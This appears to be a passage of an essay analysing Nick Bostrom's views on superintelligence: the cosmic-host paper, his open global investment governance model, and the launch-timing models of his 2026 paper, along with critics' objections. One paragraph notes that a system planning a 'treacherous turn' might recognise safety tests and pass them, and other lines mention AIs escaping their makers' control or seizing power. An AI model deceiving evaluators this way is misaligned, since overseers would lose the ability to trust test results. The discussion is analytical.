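It is also unclear whether the host would want an AI aligned with human wishes. If the host consisted mainly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control and all shared one goal, it might welcome another of the same kind. But human wishes are fairly easy to satisfy, and most people would prefer the certain use of one galaxy to a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. An AI that shared this outlook might compete less with the host for resources.

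The paper is a bullet-point draft, numbered version 0.5, and Bostrom hedges its claims heavily with "may" and "might". He states that it does not try to cover every consideration needed for an overall judgement. He also wonders whether calculating hard about how to deal with the host could itself violate cosmic norms, and notes that "Game theory may be morally suspect". The argument gives some reason to think that beings elsewhere have a stake in what humanity builds, but it is far too speculative to settle how long a government should pause AI.

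### From "tragic" to "existential catastrophe"

In a 2025 interview with Adam Ford, who records conversations about science and the future, Bostrom said that failing forever to develop superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe. Two years earlier he had used a much milder word, "tragic", when speaking to Read, but in his academic work he had called permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe for two decades.

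He also still used the milder word in Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe*, an interview given after *Deep Utopia*, where he said that humanity should develop superintelligence and that it "would be tragic if we failed". He immediately added that people should be careful about how they did it. As in his interview with Knight, he wanted whoever was in the lead to be able to slow down at the critical stages, here for "a few months, half a year, maybe a year". He feared that in a race among ten companies or countries, anyone who paused would become irrelevant and the most reckless would win.

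Bostrom also told Ford that superintelligence could arrive within a year or two. He had already allowed for such a short timeline when he spoke to Read in 2023. If it is that close, a permanent ban would have to come very soon to stop the first superintelligence. Short timelines therefore make it more likely that people will eventually build it, unless rapid progress also frightens them into acting quickly.

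Al-Sibai, in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, drew on another interview, which Bostrom gave to The London Standard in 2025. Al-Sibai reported that Bostrom had "changed his tune somewhat" by calling AGI inevitable and not opposing it. But Bostrom had wanted superintelligence since the 1990s, and he does not call AGI inevitable in the quoted parts of the interview. He said that civilisation might destroy itself in some other way first, so that "we don't even get the chance to try our luck with superintelligence".

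In the same interview, he listed four challenges: alignment, governance, the moral status of digital minds, and making sure that our superintelligence gets along with any "other super beings" that exist. The last comes from the cosmic-host paper. Bostrom's main concern there is that humanity should not build a machine that starts a conflict with such beings, though Al-Sibai took the challenge to mean that humans might have to keep the peace between warring alien machines.

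### How open global investment would work

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) turned to who should own and control AGI during its development. He proposed that companies build it, that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them, and that the government of the country where a company is based set the rules. In a preamble for the forum LessWrong, which republished the paper that August, he called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was not putting it forward with great conviction.

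In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp sells shares on the stock market. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may buy them, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Some shares carry one vote and others ten or a thousand, so the company can give more control to its founders or to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI. Bostrom leaves open whether one company or several should develop AGI.

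The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Since a government might break such a promise once AGI became valuable, Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys that the data centres needed to keep running. If enough of those countries withheld their keys, the data centres would stop until the owners got their rights back.

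He compares this arrangement with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb; CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider; and Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a worldwide satellite network.

| Model for AGI | Owners | Main drawback in Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors worldwide, private and public | People in poor countries would have little influence |
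| Manhattan Project | One government | Everyone outside that country would be excluded |
| CERN | Member governments jointly | It would be slow to set up, and secrets would be hard to protect |
| Intelsat | Governments, with votes based largely on investment | No private owners would have a personal reason to protect it |

### The case for it

Bostrom argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everybody owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world. The difference slightly favours his plan, but most people would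 own almost nothing under either. What they received would depend mainly on taxes and aid, which a national project could also provide.

His better argument is that the model relies on existing laws. Foreign shareholders can sue in American courts, and the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes. Treaties have proved easier to break. Bostrom points out that the United States promised Britain full cooperation on atomic energy after the Second World War, then ended it by law in 1946. Companies could also adopt his model quickly, whereas governments might need years to negotiate an international laboratory. That speed would matter a great deal if AGI were only a year or two away.

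Wide ownership could also make countries less desperate to win a race to AGI. A Chinese fund that owned part of AGI Corp would gain if the company succeeded, so China would have less reason to sabotage it or rush its own project. Bostrom expects only a modest effect, because China would still worry about depending on American technology for its security.

### Objections

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, objected that the plan would reward people for endangering everyone. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, to avoid adding to existential risk, and saw no reason to give a huge fortune to the founders and early investors who had accepted that risk. Bostrom replied that society should not confiscate money from people who had followed the existing rules. Governments could still tax them more, for example by adding ten percentage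 points to the rate on gains above a trillion dollars. That would reduce the fortunes but hardly answers Dai's objection, because people could still become extraordinarily rich by risking everyone's lives.

The incentive meant to protect the company creates a more damaging problem. Bostrom wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they would also lose money if a government delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, and would probably oppose that too. In the discussion of Dai's objection, a commenter described the same conflict of interest among safety researchers who invest in AI companies, since supporting strict regulation would cost them money. Open global investment would extend this conflict to pension funds and governments around the world.

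Other critics complained that the model does not deal with rogue AI or build towards a pause, according to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate. Bostrom conceded that his plan does not specifically address an AI that tries to seize power, but said that the alternatives had the same gap. Under his model, both the company and its government could refuse to release a dangerous system, whereas in a government-run project only the government could.

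One reader told Bostrom that the only safe AGI was no AGI, and would not gamble humanity's survival even at odds of 99 to 1. Bostrom replied that the paper did not address whether AGI was desirable, and that anyone who wanted to stop it completely should look elsewhere. He also said he considered successful alignment more likely than a shutdown of AI. He gave no probability for either, so he may have thought both unlikely.

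He added that the reader and the reader's family could expect to live far longer if people developed AGI, even if the chance of alignment was quite small. Bostrom would make the same person-affecting argument in his 2026 paper. The reader answered that nobody had the right to take that gamble for people who had not agreed to it, an objection that does not depend on the odds of alignment or the expected gain in lifespan.

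### The regulation he accepts

Open global investment leaves governments with considerable power. The American government could set safety standards, monitor companies, vet their technical staff and block products it considered unsafe. It could "even shut down development of more advanced models" until companies met its standards. Bostrom also considers placing officials inside the companies, because AI may advance too quickly for ordinary rule-making. He rules out nationalisation and taxes so high that they amount to confiscation.

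In some areas he favours tighter control than most countries have. He told Thought Economics that governments might allow only a few carefully monitored firms to own machines that make DNA, and that this might halve the risk from engineered diseases. He thought the social influence of AI, which he compared to that of the printing press, would be much harder to limit.

His willingness to let a government halt development is in tension with his warning about moratoriums a year earlier. The proposal sets no time limit on a shutdown, so a halt would continue for as long as nobody knew how to meet the safety standards. An agency created to enforce it might then grow in the way he had feared.

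The danger depends on how many companies are developing AGI. If several are doing so in different countries, a halt in one country would not end development everywhere. But the voluntary pauses Bostrom prefers need a leader far ahead of its rivals. To create one, he suggests that the United States could license only one company and press other countries to ban their own projects. One government could then stop the world's only major AGI project, and no competitor would be left to continue development.

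## The 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In February 2026 Bostrom released *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which turns the person-affecting case for speed into a series of mathematical models. In each model he looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest or best lives they can expect. He begins with a choice between launching today and never launching, then adds complications one at a time.

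The models leave out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the chance that we live in a simulation, though he thinks both are important. In a note above the forum version, Bostrom said he had planned a matching analysis for the impersonal view but that it "might never get done". He also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

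### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months. The operation might kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He could wait for a more skilful surgeon, though his heart might fail first. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because a person who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, while everyone now alive will die fairly soon without some medical revolution.

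This comparison fits an 85-year-old woman much better than a 15-year-old boy, who can wait decades for a better surgeon. It fits humanity as a whole only on the person-affecting view.

### Now or never

Bostrom first supposes that humanity must either launch superintelligence immediately or give it up forever. He assumes that without it, the average person would live another 40 years. He gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

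He assumes that if superintelligence is developed successfully, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of those 20-year-olds die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone who faced that same risk every year could expect to live about 1,400 years.

If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy whenever

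(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. At a P(doom) of 90 per cent, for example, the average person could expect 140 years from a launch and 40 without one.

The limit falls steeply if the medical gain is small. Suppose superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved too hard to cure. Launching would then help only if (1 − *x*) × 60 exceeded 40, so the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to 67 per cent with the 20-year gain and almost 99 per cent with the 1,400-year life.

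Bostrom unrealistically assumes that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds, but the 97 per cent limit does not depend much on this. If the treatments took 20 years to arrive and death rates stayed at the model's present-day level until then, the limit would still be about 95 per cent. The limit depends far more on whether the treatments work at all. In one copy of the paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that launching reasonably soon would raise life expectancy. In the forum copy he writes "becomes plausible", which is better wording because the result depends on an assumed medical breakthrough.

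The 97 per cent limit applies to the chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of *misaligned* superintelligence could be higher, plausibly 100 per cent on his assumptions, because a misaligned system might not kill everybody. This is a much bolder claim, because the calculation depends on survivors getting 1,400 healthy years, which a misaligned AI would not necessarily give them.

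The economist Charles Jones had already found, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), that medical gains matter more than wealth in this kind of calculation. Bostrom cites the work, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*, as a forerunner. In one of Jones's models, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds about the same amount to wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to about 35 per cent. If the value of extra money falls faster, as many economists assume, the limit is 4.9 per cent. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1 per cent, because wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

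Jones then supposed that AI would also halve the death rate, so that people lived 200 years instead of 100. This raised the limit from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. He described longer life and extinction as "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive, and extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Bostrom's limit is much higher mainly because he assumes that superintelligence would divide the death rate by 35 rather than by two.

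### How long to wait

Jones noted that it might be best to delay AI until research had made it safer, but his model did not include that option. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and in August 2025 corrected an error in the code that had hidden some cases in which a pause is best. The closest forerunner Bostrom names for the timing problem is a short model that Binder published in 2021. Binder weighed the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the dangers that build up while humanity lacks it. Bostrom keeps that structure but changes the second danger from the extinction of humanity to the death of each person.

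This change greatly increases the AI risk worth accepting. Suppose that safety research cuts AI's risk by a tenth each year. If the only danger in waiting is a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction, it is worth waiting until AI's risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the danger is instead each person's 2.5 per cent yearly chance of dying, which is Bostrom's assumption, it is worth waiting only until AI's risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

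His timing model needs four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5 per cent.
- *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 per cent.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *g* is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

Because the risk falls continuously, Bostrom converts *g* into a continuous rate, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). A launch after *t* years then carries a risk of *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and the average person's remaining life expectancy is

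E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the number of years people live while they wait for the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow a success.

To find the best date, we set the derivative of E(*t*) to zero. Dividing through by e^(−*m*₀*t*) and multiplying by *m*₁ leaves

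*p*₀e^(−*rt*) × (*m*₀ + *r*) = *m*₀ − *m*₁.

The left side begins with the risk at launch, so the best moment comes when that risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Solving for *t* gives Bostrom's formula:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best wait is zero.

If safety progress is 10 per cent a year, *r* is 0.1054, *m*₀ + *r* is 0.1304 and *m*₀ − *m*₁ is 0.0243, so the expression in brackets is 5.37 times the initial risk. An initial risk of 5 per cent gives 0.27, which means launching at once. A risk of 20 per cent gives 1.07, and dividing its logarithm by *r* gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. A risk of 50 per cent gives 2.68 and a wait of 9.4 years. All three results match Bostrom's table.

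On these assumptions, waiting is worthwhile until the risk of extinction from a launch falls to 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during the year, and each of them would have had an 81 per cent chance of surviving a launch, so those deaths would lower the average person's chance of survival by about the same amount.

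If the initial risk is 50 per cent, launching at once would give people an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would raise the average to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch.

The table gives Bostrom's waits for several rates of progress, with the stopping risk that his formula implies for each.

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once risk falls to | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
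|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch, for opposite reasons. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, a year's wait at 50 per cent risk makes the launch half a point safer, but ordinary deaths in that year take away 1.25 points, so it is better to launch now. If research removes 90 per cent a year, the same risk falls to 5 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two, so further waiting soon adds little safety. A long wait is worthwhile only between these extremes, when research takes years but reduces the risk enough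 to justify the deaths. An early launch carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction when progress is very slow and about 1 per cent when it is very fast.

One entry in Bostrom's full table is wrong. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same as for an initial risk of 80 per cent. A reader who recomputed the table for the forum discussion of the paper found that the wait should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result. The error looks like a copying mistake and doesn't affect Bostrom's argument.

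Life expectancy changes very little around the best launch date, so the exact wait matters little. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, waiting the recommended eight months gives an average of 1,121 more years of life, launching at once gives 1,120, and waiting five years gives 1,094. Waiting five years instead of eight months would reduce life expectancy by only 2.4 per cent, and it would lower the chance of human extinction from 18.6 to 11.8 per cent. Anyone with even a slight concern for future generations would probably choose the longer wait.

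Bostrom's constant death rate is a more serious problem. It treats an average of 40 remaining years as if a fortieth of humanity died every year. On his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die annually, which is less than 0.8 per cent of eight billion. Most people now alive are young enough to have decades left, but the constant rate has many of them dying sooner, so it overstates deaths in the first years of waiting by a factor of about three.

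If the formula uses a death rate of 0.78 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent, the best wait at an initial risk of 20 per cent rises from eight months to eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the right answer on Bostrom's other assumptions is much closer to a decade than to eight months. A constant rate simplifies the mathematics and does little harm to the choice between launching now and never launching, which depends on whole lifespans, but it is a poor guide to whether a pause should last months or years.

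### Impatience, better lives and caution

So far the model has counted a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about later years, and Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate, ρ. At 3 per cent, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. In the earlier formula each lifespan was 1 divided by a death rate. With discounting, it becomes 1 divided by the death rate plus ρ. A normal remaining life is then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400-year life is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6 years. The highest risk worth taking in the choice between now and never is therefore

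1 − 18.2/32.6 = 44 per cent.

A discount rate that economists would consider ordinary cuts Bostrom's limit from 97 to 44 per cent, with the medical facts unchanged. Someone who discounts the future this way values the gain from superintelligence at less than one extra lifetime, however many centuries that gain lasts.

The formula for the best date changes only slightly, with *m*₀ + ρ + *r* in place of *m*₀ + *r*:

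*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

The expression in brackets grows, so the best wait gets longer. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting has a much larger effect when progress is extremely slow. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes 0.1 per cent of the risk a year, the best wait rises from zero to 142 years. For people alive today, this amounts to a decision never to launch, because almost none of them would live to benefit.

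Bostrom next supposes that life after the launch would be better as well as longer. He gives a year of life now a quality of 1 and a year afterwards a quality of 2, and measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). Delay then also postpones a better life, so the best waits are shorter. But with a 3 per cent discount rate and progress of 10 per cent, it is best to wait whenever the risk exceeds about 34 per cent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. At that level of risk, another year of research improves people's chances of surviving to enjoy it.

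If superintelligence would make life better, impatience can also shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it. With an initial risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years. An impatient person cares less about distant centuries, and so has less to gain from a risky launch, but also wants the improvement to begin sooner.

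Finally, Bostrom accounts for risk aversion, since few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die on the spot. He uses a standard curve on which a total of *x* QALYs has a value proportional to *x*^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution. He takes γ = 0.26, a fairly mild aversion to risk, from research on how people value their own lifespans. With this value, a person would accept the double-or-die bet if the chance of winning were above 60 per cent. Without discounting, a life of 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times in the simplest model.

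The table adds these assumptions one after another, with progress set at 10 per cent a year. The waits are Bostrom's, and the limits follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which "now" beats "never" | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
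| Also, life becomes twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Also, mild aversion to risk | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Bostrom concludes that these changes move the answer in predictable directions without overturning it. That is fair for the waits in this table, which range from zero to about 11 years, but less so for the limit on acceptable risk. The 97 per cent limit comes from the simplest model. Under the assumptions he uses for most of the rest of the paper, launching immediately would be worse than never launching if the risk were above about 61 per cent.

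### Hurry first, pause later

All these models assume that somebody could launch AGI today and that safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have an AGI they could deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment.

Bostrom expects research to go fastest at the start of Phase 2. Until then, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once the real system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions, adjust it while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to help with their work. He calls this sudden improvement a "safety windfall". Researchers would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would then slow.

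In his first scenario, AGI is available immediately. The last column below applies his rates of progress to an initial risk of 50 per cent.

| Stage of the pause | Length | Share of risk removed per year | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 34.8% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26.1% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20.2% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

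The best pause here is 1.3 years, which ends exactly when progress slows. Pausing for another five years would lower the risk by only six percentage points, and in Bostrom's model the deaths and delayed benefits would outweigh that reduction. The best pause would be 6.3 years if the initial risk were 80 per cent, 3.6 months if it were 5 per cent, and no pause if it were 1 per cent.

Bostrom works through eight scenarios, with AGI up to 20 years away, and seven levels of initial risk. In 44 of the 56 combinations, some pause is best, usually for months or a few years. But in 32 of those 44, it lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would suddenly slow. The lengths therefore largely depend on his assumptions about the pace of research. If the period of fast progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the recommended pauses would be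 longer. The general advice to pause while research is fast is more reliable, and it would hold for almost any schedule in which the gains come early.

He then lets the decision-maker speed up Phase 1 as well. Suppose that AGI would normally arrive in ten years, that the risk would be 50 per cent if it were launched today, and that research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until AGI exists. The best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Superintelligence would then arrive 8.7 years before AGI normally would have.

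Bostrom's table of dates does not show that this plan raises the risk at launch. The risk would be about 26 per cent after the hurried start, compared with about 16 per cent if developers took the normal ten years and then made the same pause. The hurried plan still scores higher in the model because ten years of deaths and discounting outweigh the extra ten percentage points of risk.

The model also assumes that the windfall would be equally large no matter how little research came before it. This seems doubtful, because researchers who had spent ten years developing ways to inspect weaker systems would probably learn more from the first months with a real AGI than researchers who had hardly begun. If the windfall depends on this preparation, that weakens the case for hurrying through Phase 1 but not the case for pausing in Phase 2.

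Bostrom also considers what would happen if death rates changed once AGI was close. AI tools might spread biological weapons or help start a war, or new medicines might save many lives. He thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely, since new medicines need years of trials before they reach most of the world. With AGI available at once and an initial risk of 80 per cent, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If the death rate instead fell immediately to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 18 years, or almost 34 for people with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

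This agrees with the point in the *Superintelligence 27* notes that better medicine weakens the case for haste, and the prospect of such medicine could be enough. Bostrom writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years, because most of us could expect to live to see it. Anyone who accepts his models has a strong reason to support research on ageing, because fewer people would then die while AI was being made safe.

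### Letting tests decide

In the models above, the decision-maker knows how dangerous the system is and chooses a launch date in advance. In practice nobody knows how dangerous it is, though tests could help them find out. Bostrom therefore builds another model in which the decision-maker follows a rule for whether to launch or keep working, based on the test results.

When AGI first exists, its risk could be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. The decision-maker considers all seven equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. Safety work then reduces the risk on the schedule described above. Researchers run a test each time the remaining risk falls by another fifth. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing a test. One test therefore reveals little, but very dangerous systems tend to fail repeatedly.

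At the first test, for example, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. Safe systems pass more often than dangerous ones, so the decision-maker should lower the estimate to about 24 per cent if the system passes and raise it to about 64 per cent if it fails. These estimates come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

To find the best rule, Bostrom treats the problem as a partially observed Markov decision process, a method for making repeated choices when the true situation can only be inferred from imperfect signals. A computer works backwards from a distant final date in steps of about 18 days. At each step, it compares the value of launching with the value of waiting for more evidence.

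Under the resulting rule, the decision-maker launches early after a run of passed tests and late after repeated failures. In the first scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In the second, where the slower stage of research removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Testing benefits the decision-maker in all eight scenarios, but never by more than 3.6 per cent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are weak and infrequent.

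The model also depends on dangerous systems failing safety tests more often than safe ones. A system planning the treacherous turn that Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* might recognise a test and pass it as easily as a safe system would, in which case repeated passes would be no reason to launch. For the model to work, tests would have to detect hidden aims, perhaps by examining the system's internal workings. Bostrom adds that the people in charge must be willing to let the results change their decision.

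### Whose interests favour speed

Some people's best launch date differs from the average person's. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and less time to wait for better odds.

His formula can show how far their interests diverge. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, with no discounting. A woman with an average of five years left should want an immediate launch, as she should at any initial risk below about 65 per cent. A man with 60 years left should prefer to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk has fallen to about 13 per cent. On the model's assumptions, the woman would have only about an 8 per cent chance of living that long.

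Bostrom then applies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If society gives extra weight to the interests of sick, poor and elderly people, and those interests favour speed, the best launch date for society moves earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, because their shorter life expectancy more than offsets their younger age, which would otherwise favour a slower pace.

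It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, because an 80-year-old has fewer years ahead but has already had many more. Bostrom does not think those past years should count against her. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old has had less life so far, but that doesn't seem to give him a stronger claim to the dose. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects people around 80 to have the shortest lifespans, because the young will benefit from decades of medical progress.

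Bostrom accepts that the best wait would be significantly longer if a life were more or less complete at about 70, so that dying at 30 is a tragedy but living to 300 adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and old people would have little to gain from a successful one. But he rejects this view of life. He suspects that years after 70 seem less valuable because they now tend to bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, which superintelligence might prevent. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of their remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

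The study is good evidence that very old and sick people want to go on living. It cannot show whether they would value a thousand more years, which provide most of the benefit in Bostrom's simplest model. Bostrom also does not calculate how much his argument about the worst-off should shorten the wait before launch. It could be a few weeks or several years.

People also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

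### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The harbor is the ability to build AGI, and the berth is its full deployment. He suggests developers move quickly until they have that ability, then be ready to slow down while they increase the system's power and release it. A brief pause would do the most good at that final stage.

His models support the second half of this advice better than the first. Pausing once the real system exists makes sense if safety research goes fastest at that point, and many people who reject the person-affecting view could agree. The case for moving quickly beforehand depends on counting only people now alive, on a high yearly death rate, and on a safety windfall that needs little preparation.

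Bostrom does not present the phrase as a policy, and he writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but in reality many companies and governments influence it and none controls it. An attempt to bring about a good pause might produce a bad one, or a permanent ban.

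## Objections to the 2026 model and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong in February 2026 and answered several critics in the comments. Most of them objected to what he had left out, above all people's wishes for the world after they die, and few disputed his algebra.

### What people want besides a long life

Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that Bostrom's formulas include only the length and quality of people's lives. People also want their children to thrive and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. Kulveit said the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate.

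Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said he would not endorse the person-affecting stance "all-things-considered". He thought it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which someone unsure about ethics gives each theory some seats. He repeated that concern for children and concern for parents pull the launch date in opposite directions. He also replied that AI could explain the world better and that most people already use devices they don't understand. The wish that the world not end, he said, belonged in the impersonal analysis, which he had "(lamely)" set aside.

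That last reply is the weakest. People now alive want humanity to outlive them, so a model of their interests is incomplete without that wish. Nor does the wish cancel out the way family concerns might, because old and young people can both have it, and it gives all of them a reason to accept less risk.

The reader who had found the error in Bostrom's table also measured how much this omission matters. The reader assumed that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, then found the latest launch date those people would accept. Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months when the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In that case, giving up a tenth of life expectancy leaves an expected 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the longer wait cuts the chance of extinction at launch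 from 18.6 to about 6 per cent. Every launch date in the table became at least four years later, and at least 28 years later for people willing to give up half.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, but it is a modest sacrifice, and it makes the wait in this example about sixteen times as long. Bostrom's advice to wait only a few months therefore suits people who care almost nothing about what happens after they die.

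### Whether most people share those wishes

One commenter defended Bostrom by arguing that few people care much about humanity's distant future. Birth rates are falling around the world, politicians argue mainly about the living, and carbon emissions keep rising after decades of debate. The commenter also cited a study in which Schubert and colleagues reported that, when asked in the most straightforward way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad".

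Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that people's concern for the future of humanity may be incoherent but is "really quite strong". He imagined asking a politician how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He was confident that almost any politician would call this extremely catastrophic.

The commenter's evidence shows that people give the far future less weight than Bostrom's early papers did, but not that they give it no weight, as Bostrom's model assumes. A couple who decide against a third child may still be appalled by the idea of a last generation. The people in the study could also think extinction terrible without thinking it uniquely bad. Habryka's evidence is no stronger, since he cited no survey and relied on a hypothetical politician.

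Judging people by their behaviour also weakens the other side of Bostrom's calculation. Another commenter pointed out that societies give almost no priority to extremely long lives. Bostrom thought there was "at least a somewhat decent chance" that cryonics could already preserve people successfully, yet hardly anyone signs up for it. He blamed social obstacles, but if low birth rates are evidence that people care little about posterity, then so few people choosing cryonics is evidence that they care little about living to 1,400.

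### A premise that decides the result

In his main and harsher objection, Habryka compared Bostrom's standpoint to that of someone who does not want to die and is indifferent to killing other people, and called it "deeply sociopathic". He argued that the premise settles the answer before any mathematics. On his account, if humanity may risk almost anything for the chance to give the present generation long lives, and only AI can provide them, then humanity should gamble on AI.

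The accusation of sociopathy is unfair because the person-affecting view counts the interests of all eight billion people alive. As another commenter replied, many altruists sincerely hold this view because they think helping existing people matters more than creating new happy ones.

Habryka also argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's simplest model does imply this. Suppose an alchemist in 1300 had offered humanity an elixir with a 10 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 healthy years and a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Under the model, people who expected to live another 40 years should have drunk it, in which case we would probably never have existed.

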